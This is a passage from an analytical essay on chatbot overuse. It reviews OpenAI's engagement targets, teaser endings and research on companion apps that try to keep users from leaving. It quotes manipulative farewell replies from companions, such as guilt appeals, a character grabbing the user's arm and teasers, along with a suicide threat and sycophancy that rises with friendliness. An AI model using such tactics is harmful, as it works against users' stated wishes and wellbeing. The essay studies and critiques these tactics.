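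According to press reports, OpenAI watches ChatGPT usage closely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the company also aimed for a billion weekly users by then but missed that target. Fortune (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal article, reposted by Low (2025), quotes Altman's memo, which called for "better use of user signals".

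None of these reports mentions a target for minutes or messages, so they are compatible with OpenAI's statements. But return visits are also a form of usage. If OpenAI chose HH partly because people came back to it more often, the company was optimizing for engagement, even if it never looked at session length.

The 5 percent goal shows how much such a target leaves open. The number of people who use ChatGPT on an average day is

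$$\text{daily users} = \text{weekly users} \times \frac{\text{days of use per week}}{7}$$

so OpenAI could reach the goal by attracting 5 percent more people, or by getting its existing users to open ChatGPT on 4.2 days a week instead of 4.

However, OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions. A company trying to maximize session length would have no reason to do this, though the research on short video suggests that reminders people can dismiss may save them very little time.

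### Who pays for a longer conversation

Every reply from a chatbot uses computing power, so a long conversation costs the company more than a short one. When Chai used its reward model to pick each reply from 16 drafts instead of 4, conversations became about 14 percent longer. But each reply took four times as much computing and users had to wait longer for it, so the company went back to 4 drafts.

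With a flat subscription, the company bears the cost of heavy use. Suppose subscribers pay $20 a month and each reply costs the company 1 cent. A subscriber who gets 300 replies a month leaves the company $17, and one who gets 1,000 leaves it $10. In any single month, the company earns more if people write less. But if the light user cancels after 5 months and the heavy user after 12, the company earns $85 from the first and $120 from the second. A company that sells subscriptions therefore has little reason to prolong a conversation for its own sake, but plenty of reason to make the product hard to give up. Bloomberg reports that subscriber cancellations remain a problem for OpenAI.

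Advertising can make each additional reply profitable. If a reply costs the company 1 cent and an ad shown with every tenth reply earns 20 cents, the company makes an average of 1 cent per reply. If the ad earns only 5 cents, the company loses half a cent per reply, so advertising gives it no reason to want more replies.

ChatGPT now has both kinds of revenue. Coinlive dates the first ad test to February 9, 2026, and the launch of a self-service platform for advertisers to May 5. Ads appear in the free version and the cheap Go plan, but not in the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. Advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, according to OpenAI's help page. Paying by the view gives OpenAI a more direct reason to want longer conversations, since they have room for more ads even if nobody clicks on them.

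Free users can also turn off the ads by accepting fewer messages a day, as OpenAI explained when the test began. The company evidently treats free messages as a cost that ads help to cover. People who want to limit their use can therefore choose this option and get an ad-free chatbot too, although few will think of it as a commitment device.

OpenAI's managers say they rank users' trust above revenue. Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned about the commercial incentives that advertising creates, according to the trade publication Communicate. OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and no published evidence shows that they have.

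Companion apps can also charge for a particular kind of conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the companion app Replika began charging for erotic messages around 2020. Distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. A company that charges this way can profit from people's attachment to a chatbot even if they don't talk to it for longer.

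### How often current models prolong conversations

In March 2026, ChatGPT users began posting examples of answers that ended with a teaser. In one example described by MediaCat UK, ChatGPT answered a question about a layered haircut called a wolf cut, then mentioned "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut, without saying what it was.

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a post by a researcher who was about to join the safety lab Apollo Research, tested how common such endings are. The author sent ordinary requests to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found no teasers in 864 replies. Offers to do more work were much more common, ranging from 6 percent of replies for Gemini 3 Flash to 71 percent for GPT-5.4 mini.

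An unrequested offer can also prolong a conversation, but it is less manipulative than a teaser. If a chatbot offers to turn a recipe into a shopping list, the user knows what they would get and can decide whether they want it. With a teaser, the user has to continue to find out whether continuing was worthwhile.

Other researchers use broader definitions. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a test of manipulative replies, has a "user retention" category that covers attempts to befriend users or draw them into longer conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines "engagement hooks" as any tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. It tested 26 models, including several released in September 2026, on 969 opening messages, a third of them from real ChatGPT conversations and the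 rest rewritten from such conversations.

Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, found hooks in 49 percent of the replies it checked for them. GPT-5.4 found them in 79 percent. The lower figure is more credible because, in a small comparison with human judges, Claude's judgments about hooks matched people's 82.5 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4's matched only 57.5 percent of the time. The people agreed with each other 95 percent of the time.

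Neither figure measures how often hooks occur in everyday use, because the researchers kept only messages that had already led some model to break one of their rules. Many of these messages are small talk or about personal problems, so it is also harder to tell what the user asked for. Slightly rewording a message changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons.

The differences between models are more informative, since every model answered the same messages. The share of replies with hooks differed by more than 50 percentage points between the best and worst models. Grok 4.7, from September 2026, used the fewest, and Claude Opus 4.6, judging its own replies, found hooks in 36 percent of those checked. Developers can therefore reduce the behavior if they want to. Huang and colleagues also looked at real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had followed all their rules but a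 later one hadn't. Hooks made up 126 of the 273 violations they confirmed, more than any other kind, so a test of first replies can miss many of them.

The tests in the post on teasers and the main test by Huang and colleagues both left out the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company adds to conversations in its own app. This may be why the post's author found no teasers in those tests. The author could still get one from the ChatGPT website on March 16 by asking how to rake a yard, but not on March 17. Users had reported teasers from several models at about the same time, and the teasers seemed to disappear from all of them together. The author suspects that OpenAI had changed the system prompt, probably without expecting this result, and then corrected it. If so, a company can make its chatbots start or stop teasing users within a day, without retraining them.

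## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, often respond to a user's goodbye with lines similar to the teasers that some chatbots put at the end of their answers. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that five popular apps tried to delay the user's departure in 37 percent of the replies to goodbyes that the researchers collected. In their experiments, the most effective reply led people to send almost 16 times as many further messages as an ordinary goodbye did, though this was still fewer than four messages.

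### How often people say goodbye

Users can leave a chatbot by closing the app, but some say goodbye first. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewell expressions, such as "gtg" ("got to go"). They found at least one in 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app. The figure was 12 percent in a study where people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day.

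More than half of the longest conversations contained a goodbye. The researchers conclude that people who are more involved in a conversation are more likely to announce that they are leaving. That may be true, but a longer conversation also has more chances to include a goodbye phrase for another reason, such as when the user describes saying goodbye to a friend.

### Six ways to delay a departure

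The researchers then tested six apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion before sending a preset goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six groups.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
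| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing the user for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user would miss | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraining the user | grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | continues the conversation | 3% |

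The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used several tactics. PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59 percent, followed by Talkie with 57, Replika with 31, Character.AI with 26.5 and Chai with 13.5. Flourish had none. The 37 percent average excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31 percent.

The most common tactic, asking something like "You're leaving already?", is also the mildest. Friends often ask each other this, and many people would take it as a compliment. But even without the replies that used this tactic, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps were manipulative.

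It is less clear why the apps do this. Chai, which had trained a model to favor replies that kept users writing, had the lowest rate of the five. Perhaps that training doesn't lead to clingy replies to goodbyes, or Chai had changed its method since describing it in 2023. The researchers chatted with popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. Users can create characters on such apps, so a jealous boyfriend character may grab the user's arm because his creator wrote him that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from a model's training or from the developers' instructions, so the audit doesn't show that the companies chose them to increase usage.

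Some users may want a companion that discourages them from leaving. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. One came from a user who had fallen in love with "Clingy GF", a character that Character.AI had recommended. Children are less likely to have chosen a clingy companion. In a safety report quoted by FlowingData, the U.S. Public Interest Research Group found that two of the AI toys it tested sometimes discouraged testers from leaving.

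### What the replies did

To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told participants that the required time was over and asked them to send one of three goodbyes, such as "I'm going to head off now". Jessie answered with one of six randomly assigned replies. One was an ordinary goodbye, and the other five covered every tactic in the audit except ignoring the user.

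Participants could then end the conversation with a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They earned 17 cents for each extra minute but didn't know this beforehand, so they couldn't have stayed for the money. The researchers recorded how long participants stayed and how much they wrote.

The last column of the following table comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people read a short exchange from a made-up companion app and rated how strongly they intended to stop using it.

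| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further time | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

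All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The paper's best-known figure, that such replies raise engagement "by up to 14×", is based on an average of 3.60 messages after the most effective reply and 0.23 after an ordinary goodbye, an increase of more than 14 times the lower number. The figure is so large mainly because people rarely responded to an ordinary goodbye. An average of 0.23 means that at least 77 percent of them sent nothing more. The most effective reply also added 82 seconds to the conversation, and the messages averaged fewer than five words.

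Some of this increase occurs because users have to write back to hear the "one more thing", whereas "Goodbye and take care" calls for no answer. The researchers didn't test a friendly question such as "Do you have plans for tonight?", so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from manipulation and how much would come from any reply that invites an answer.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on knowing the chatbot for long. In another experiment, 1,160 people chatted with Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The "one more thing" reply prolonged the conversation about equally in both cases.

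### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Curiosity seems to explain why people stayed better than enjoyment does. The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after reading Jessie's reply. In the experiment with the two conversation lengths, participants rated how much they enjoyed the idea of continuing at about 57 out of 100, whether Jessie had sent a teaser or simply said goodbye. Their curiosity was about 68 after the teaser and 51 after the goodbye. In the first experiment, anger also helped explain why people wrote more after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Angry users apparently sent a quick retort and left. Guilt made no detectable difference.

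This is decent evidence that enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed, but the case for curiosity is weaker. Participants answered after the conversation ended, so those who had stayed may have concluded that they must have been curious. The enjoyment questions were about whether participants had expected continuing to be fun, not whether it was. In the researchers' statistical model, curiosity accounts for only about 0.3 extra messages per person, which is a small part of the total effect if that was anywhere near the 3.4 messages in the first experiment.

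Participants' messages suggest another explanation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had responded to one of the manipulative replies. About 43 percent of these participants were polite, 31 percent were curious and 15 percent reacted negatively. Three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. One person whom Jessie had tried to restrain offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

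Replying out of politeness or anger is different from being tempted to keep talking. Someone who writes "You take care of yourself too" is making a small social effort to end the conversation, much as a customer who cancels a subscription has to get past a pleading salesperson. A time limit might help someone who is tempted, but a polite user mainly needs to feel that it is fine to leave without answering.

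Curiosity can be a temptation if people later wish they hadn't given in to it. Appealing to it can also be deceptive. Unlike a friend, who usually has something in mind, a chatbot that offers "one more thing" produces it only after the user asks, so the user can't be sure there was anything worth staying for.

In the experiment on quitting, participants were much more inclined to abandon the app when the chatbot begged or grabbed them, but not when it used the teaser. A company that compared replies by the number of messages they produced would choose the teaser, and might never see a problem in its cancellation data. However, participants only imagined how they would react to a fictional app, and real users might tire of the trick. In a later talk, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people from leaving if they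 notice the manipulative intent.

### Does a goodbye settle what the user wants?

In most research on unwanted use, including the Netflix experiment, it is hard to find out what people want. But a user who writes "I'm going to head off now" has said that they want to leave. If a chatbot's reply keeps them there, it works against a wish they stated seconds earlier. Because the experiment changed only the reply, we also know that the reply caused the extra messages.

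However, no part of the research measured the effect on people who had decided to leave on their own. The audit tested real apps with a simulated user, and people in the experiments said goodbye because a pop-up had told them to, so some may have been happy to continue. Three quarters of those who wrote back repeated their wish to leave, which makes it likely that most did want to go, but the researchers read only conversations that had continued.

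Even a real goodbye can be tentative. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) quotes De Freitas saying that people might say goodbye "like 10 times before leaving". A goodbye also comes too late to reveal most overuse, because someone who has chatted for longer than planned did so before the chatbot did anything to stop them from leaving.

The additional overuse appears to be tiny. If we weight the five tested tactics by how often they appeared in the audit, a manipulative reply adds about 40 seconds on average. Since 37 percent of replies were manipulative, that is about 15 seconds per goodbye. People said goodbye in only 12 to 23 percent of conversations, so the average per conversation is between 2 and 4 seconds. By comparison, the time limits in the 2020 experiment cut social media use by 22 minutes a day.

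This estimate could be far too low for people who are attached to their companions, because participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most. It also leaves out attempts to bring users back. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with chatbots. When one of them left for school, his companion told him to enjoy the day and said it wanted to hear all about it that night. A reply like this wouldn't add any time after the goodbye, but it could well lead to another conversation.

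However, companion chatbots don't always create a lasting habit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned to chat with a companion to people assigned to play word games. In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 22 percent of the chatbot group said they had kept chatting, while 62 percent of the word-game group said they had kept playing. The participants hadn't sought out a companion themselves, so they may have been less likely than typical users of companion apps to become attached.

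### When users want to delete the app

Persuading someone not to delete an app could matter much more than delaying a single goodbye. Deleting an app is a simple commitment device that makes every later session harder to start, so a message that changes the user's mind affects all of those sessions.

Shen and colleagues describe a pop-up that Character.AI showed people who were about to delete their accounts. It warned that they would lose their characters and chats, along with "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". People need to know that they can't recover their chats, but the mention of love adds no necessary information. One Reddit user called the message manipulative and worried that it would make children reconsider leaving.

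Companions can make similar appeals themselves. In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues told characters on five companion apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app (*Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026). Linky's character asked, "Why would you do that?" Nomi's asked the user not to go and said it would miss them deeply. The researchers sent only one such message per app, so the replies show that companions can respond this way but not how often they do.

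A woman interviewed by Chen and Hiniker decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". She ended the relationship anyway. When she logged in several years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. Another participant wanted to leave the app Kindroid but returned because the companions looked so lifelike when they moved and talked. No farewell message was involved in that case, which could be one of temptation.

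In the most extreme case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a user wanted to break up. She left anyway, and the experience made her afraid to try another AI relationship. Her reaction fits the experiment on quitting, in which coercive replies were the most likely to drive people away. But Chen and Hiniker recruited some participants because they had posted about their relationships online, so their stories may be more dramatic than most. None of these studies measured how many users cancel a deletion because of what an app or companion tells them.

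### Reminders every three hours

New York and California have passed laws that require companion chatbots to interrupt long conversations. New York's law took effect in November 2025. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a notice at the beginning of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if the user continues. The notice has to state that the user isn't communicating with a human, but it doesn't have to suggest a break, although the governor's announcement lists the rule under "Interrupt extended use" (reprinted in Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*).

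California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, does require a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, but California Legislature's *CA SB243* limits this duty to users the company knows are minors. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, individuals can sue under California's law, while only the attorney general can seek penalties under New York's.

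A teenager who has five half-hour conversations a day spends two and a half hours with a companion without reaching the three-hour threshold. Neither reminder would have appeared during the short conversations in the audit, in which more than a third of the five apps' replies tried to stop the user from leaving.

The two messages also address different problems. Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) that people start to treat a chatbot like a person even when they know it is an AI, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. Chen and Hiniker's interviews give some reason to doubt this. One man said he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but he still felt she existed, so he would learn nothing new from a reminder. It may help others, since Shen says in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* that some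 users don't know chatbots aren't real.

It is unclear whether such reminders, or the ones OpenAI voluntarily added to ChatGPT, reduce chatbot use. As with the pop-ups on short-video apps, people who leave soon after a reminder may have been about to leave anyway.

Companies could use their own logs to help test whether a three-hour reminder works. If it does, many more conversations should end just after the three-hour mark than just before it. Companies would also have to check whether these users came back ten minutes later, and whether they spent less time with the chatbot over the following weeks.

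Lawmakers could also regulate what chatbots say. An earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have required companies to prevent their chatbots from encouraging more engagement or usage, according to an analysis for the state legislature, but the final law has no such requirement. China's draft rules would have required companies to prompt users to take a break after two hours and give them an easy way to leave, and would have banned designs that trap users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final rules took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Quality of service requirement in interim measures*.

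A rule about farewells would be fairly easy to check, because a regulator could repeat the audit by saying goodbye a few hundred times and reading the replies. Flourish gave 0 manipulative replies out of 200, which suggests that companies could comply. Regulators would find it harder to decide whether to make an exception for adults who choose a possessive character and want it to stay in character when they leave.

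## Four-week randomized trials of chatbot use

The farewell experiments lasted less than an hour, too short to show whether people grow attached to a chatbot or tire of it. Other researchers have followed users for several weeks. In the largest of these trials, people found a chatbot that acted like a friend slightly less engaging over the month, yet they became sadder about losing it. This pattern resembles one seen in addiction, but it differs from using a chatbot for longer than planned, which none of the trials measured.

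### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk to a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages in total.

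The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The last two come closest to measuring unwanted use, although neither measures how much time people would rather have spent elsewhere. If an engaging voice made a chatbot harder to stop using, we would expect people assigned to that voice to report more problematic use than people assigned to text.

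The October 2025 version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on the four outcomes, even though both people and chatbots behaved differently across conditions. But the trial could have missed a small effect. With about 330 people using each mode, a simple comparison would reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, whereas leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's mood by only 0.06 standard deviations.

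An earlier companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (spring 2025), linked voice to better emotional well-being in the same trial "when controlling for usage duration", that is, among people who used the chatbot for equally long. This adjustment can mislead, because the mode may affect how long people talk.

Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness but makes everyone talk 10 minutes longer each day. With text, lonely people talk for 20 minutes a day and others for 10. With voice, lonely people talk for 30 minutes and others for 20. If we compare only people who talk for 20 minutes, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are, so voice seems to protect against loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem.

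### Why heavier users fared worse

Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomized the kind of chatbot and conversation but let participants decide how much to talk.

People may talk to a chatbot more because they are having a lonely month. The companion report found that people who were lonely at the start of the trial had worse outcomes at the end. Researchers can adjust for loneliness on the first day, but not for a breakup in the second week that makes a person both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot.

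*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more inclined to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use may have made them lonelier later. Following people for a year helps to establish whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, but it can't rule out that something else caused both.

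Even if heavy use did cause loneliness, people might have planned every minute of it.

### How to make a chatbot friendlier by degrees

Changing a chatbot's voice leaves much of its behavior unchanged. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, talks about experiences as if it had lived them, and shows interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one is cold and formal.

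The researchers could have written instructions for each version, but users can often talk a chatbot out of its instructions by asking it to act more like a tool. They used a steering vector instead. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another such list that researchers add to them while the model is running. If h is the model's internal representation at one stage of processing and v is the steering vector, the model continues with

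$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

To find v, the researchers collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely. The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added. At 0 the model behaves normally, at 1 it strongly seeks a relationship, and at −1 it avoids one. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the model, Llama-3.1-70B, became steadily friendlier as λ rose and remained coherent.

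The chatbot also became more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Its average sycophancy score was 37 percent at λ = −1.5 and 89 percent at λ = 1.5, though the main trials used a narrower range of λ. Some participants may therefore have responded more to the chatbot's agreement with them than to its attempts to befriend them.

The two main trials involved 3,534 British adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomized which of five values of λ each person got, whether they discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are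 less reliable than comparisons within them.

### Less liking, more wanting

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between "liking," the pleasure people get from an experience, and "wanting," the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction may want a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

The researchers measured liking by asking participants after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot had been. They measured wanting mainly with a weekly question about whether participants felt sad that the week's conversations were over. The following table compares the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions on scales from 0 to 100.

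| Outcome | Average advantage of relationship-seeking versions | Development over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points | advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (could be chance) | stable |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 | fell in all groups, faster with friendlier versions |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 | rose in all groups, faster with friendlier versions |
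| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 | measured only before and after |

Liking for the relationship-seeking versions fell modestly, by 0.17 points per conversation or about 3 points over the month, while liking for the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per conversation. More than half of the relationship-seeking versions' lost advantage therefore came from people coming to like the cold ones more. A company that tested both versions in single conversations would still overestimate how much people prefer the relationship-seeking one a month later.

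Sadness about the end of each week's conversations rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, but most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access. They may have taken that week's question to be about the end of all their conversations, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that attachment had been building steadily.

Participants' stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship is better evidence of a lasting effect. It was 5.8 points higher after a month with a relationship-seeking version, and 7.5 points higher after a month of emotional conversations than after a month of political conversations. Among people who had only one session, neither difference was distinguishable from chance a month later.

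The researchers also let participants say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took time but earned them nothing. About 44 percent did, and the odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. However, the relationship-seeking versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. As in the farewell experiments, politeness may partly explain the goodbyes.

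Kirk and colleagues estimated trends in liking and wanting for each participant to see whether the two diverged. Both rose for 45 percent of participants and both fell for 18 percent. Another 14 percent came to like the chatbot more without wanting it more. The other 23 percent came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence forming.

The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it includes a person whose ratings fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point. It therefore doesn't show that nearly a quarter of participants became dependent. The comparison between versions is more useful. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who got a relationship-seeking version than among those who got a relationship-avoiding one, or one additional person for every 23. The difference was about 9 points, or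 one in 11, between people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version and people who discussed politics with a cold one.

### The most effective dose

A chatbot can be too friendly. People found the model most engaging, became most attached to it and were most interested in future companionship when λ was about 0.5. Ratings and attachment were lower when λ was 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a robot looks almost human.

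Commercial models may be approaching the level of relationship-seeking that produces the most attachment. The researchers scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the experimental model at λ = 0.28. A company that kept increasing relationship-seeking for as long as users' ratings rose would probably stop near λ = 0.5, where attachment is also greatest.

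The estimate is rough because another AI model scored the replies and because products differ in many ways besides friendliness. Participants were also paid to talk to an experimental chatbot at set times. People who choose a companion app may prefer a friendlier chatbot.

### No lasting benefit

People were in a slightly better mood (2.5 points out of 100) after talking with a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot than after talking with a relationship-avoiding one. This difference shrank over the month, and at the end there was no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combines answers about depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero, with a margin of error of ±0.05 standard deviations.

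People who discussed their emotions for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but no worse than people who had only one session. It seems that discussing politics helped a little and discussing emotions had no effect, but this explanation is tentative because people weren't randomly assigned between the trials.

As in the Facebook experiments, effects on well-being can't show whether people used the product too much. The result matters more for people who use a chatbot because they think it will make them feel better in the long run.

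### Why wanting more isn't the same as overuse

People can want a chatbot more and like it less without having a self-control problem. Consider someone who gets the following value from an evening:

| | First week | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|
| Evening with the chatbot (liking) | 10 | 4 |
| Evening without it | 5 | −2 |
| Difference (wanting) | 5 | 6 |

The conversations have become less enjoyable, but evenings without them have worsened even more, so this person has more reason to chat. If they plan half an hour with the chatbot each evening and stop on time, they face no temptation, and a time limit would not help them.

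They may still have made a mistake. In the fourth week, even an evening with the chatbot is worth less to them than an evening without it was in the first week, and someone who had foreseen this might never have started. But that mistake would be projection bias, which people can have even if they never use the chatbot more than they planned.

Conversely, people can have a self-control problem even if their liking and wanting stay the same. The person in the earlier example who plans to spend 30 minutes but stays for 50 might enjoy the product as much in the fourth week as in the first, feel no sadder without it, and still overuse it every evening.

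The two ideas overlap when wanting is a temptation, an urge that people don't endorse. But Kirk and colleagues didn't ask whether participants endorsed their sadness or wished to be rid of it. They also couldn't observe overuse, because they set the schedule and paid people to follow it.

Allcott and colleagues' test counts a feature as engaging if people want to allow themselves more use of it in future. People who had talked to a friendlier chatbot expected to seek more AI companionship, but this does not show that the chatbot passes the test, because they were asked how likely they were to seek it, not whether they wanted to. Someone who dreads going back to a chatbot but expects to give in would also choose a high number.

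Researchers could use the same steering method to test whether a friendlier chatbot is engaging or addictive, but they would have to change what participants do. They could ask people on Sunday how long they want to talk each day, then let them talk for as long as they like. If the friendlier chatbot lengthened conversations, it would look engaging if people had also planned to talk longer, and addictive if they hadn't.

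### Three weeks with Replika

In both trials, every randomly assigned group talked to a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano instead randomly assigned 183 Americans and others recruited online to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either talking to the companion app Replika or playing word games.

Overall, Replika had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. The trial was so small that it would probably have missed an effect as small as those of leaving Facebook. It can more easily rule out the dramatic changes that some critics and users describe, at least for people who hadn't sought out a companion chatbot.

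People who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more humanlike, and people who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the desire for company leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, which then affects their social lives. But they randomized neither the desire nor the perception. They also measured the size of the impact but not its direction, so someone who thought Replika had helped a friendship could get the same score as someone who thought it had damaged one.

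The researchers predicted before the trial that Replika would be no more habit-forming than word games. The follow-up described earlier supports this prediction, since far more people kept playing than kept chatting. That difference alone does not show that word games are more dangerous.

### People who say they are addicted

Randomized trials include few people with severe problems, so researchers have also looked for them online. Shen and colleagues analyzed 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums and distinguished three types of addiction: "Escapist Roleplay", in which people lose themselves in fictional worlds; "Pseudosocial Companion", in which a chatbot serves as a friend or partner; and "Epistemic Rabbit Hole", in which people keep pursuing questions.

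They trace all three to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with hardly any effort. A feed has to predict what someone would like to see next, whereas a chatbot user can ask for it. This might make chatbots both more satisfying and harder to leave, so we can't tell from ease alone which conversations people regret.

Accounts like these can establish that a problem exists. People write that they keep returning to a chatbot they are trying to quit, a conflict between plans and behavior that surveys about loneliness would miss. The strategies people found helpful for recovery also varied between the three types, a difference that an average would hide. This suggests that a single remedy, such as a time limit, won't suit everyone.

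But the researchers selected these entries because they described addictive use, so they can't show how common it is. Even if only one user in a thousand had a serious problem, those users could fill a forum with their stories, while people who used a chatbot for half an hour and closed it would have nothing to post about. People may also misjudge whether they are addicted. In the survey of Instagram users discussed earlier, far more people called themselves addicted than had symptoms that put them at risk.

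The accounts also can't isolate the effect of a chatbot's design. Someone who spends all night in a role-play may be escaping from a bad job or an unhappy home, and might otherwise have spent the night on a video game. That person still has a problem, but making the chatbot colder might only shift it to another activity.

### Paying ChatGPT users to stop

The methods used to study social media would measure unwanted chatbot use more directly. One study has paid chatbot users to abstain, but no published study appears to have compared their ideal use with logs of their actual use, or to have offered them optional time limits like those in the 2020 experiment.

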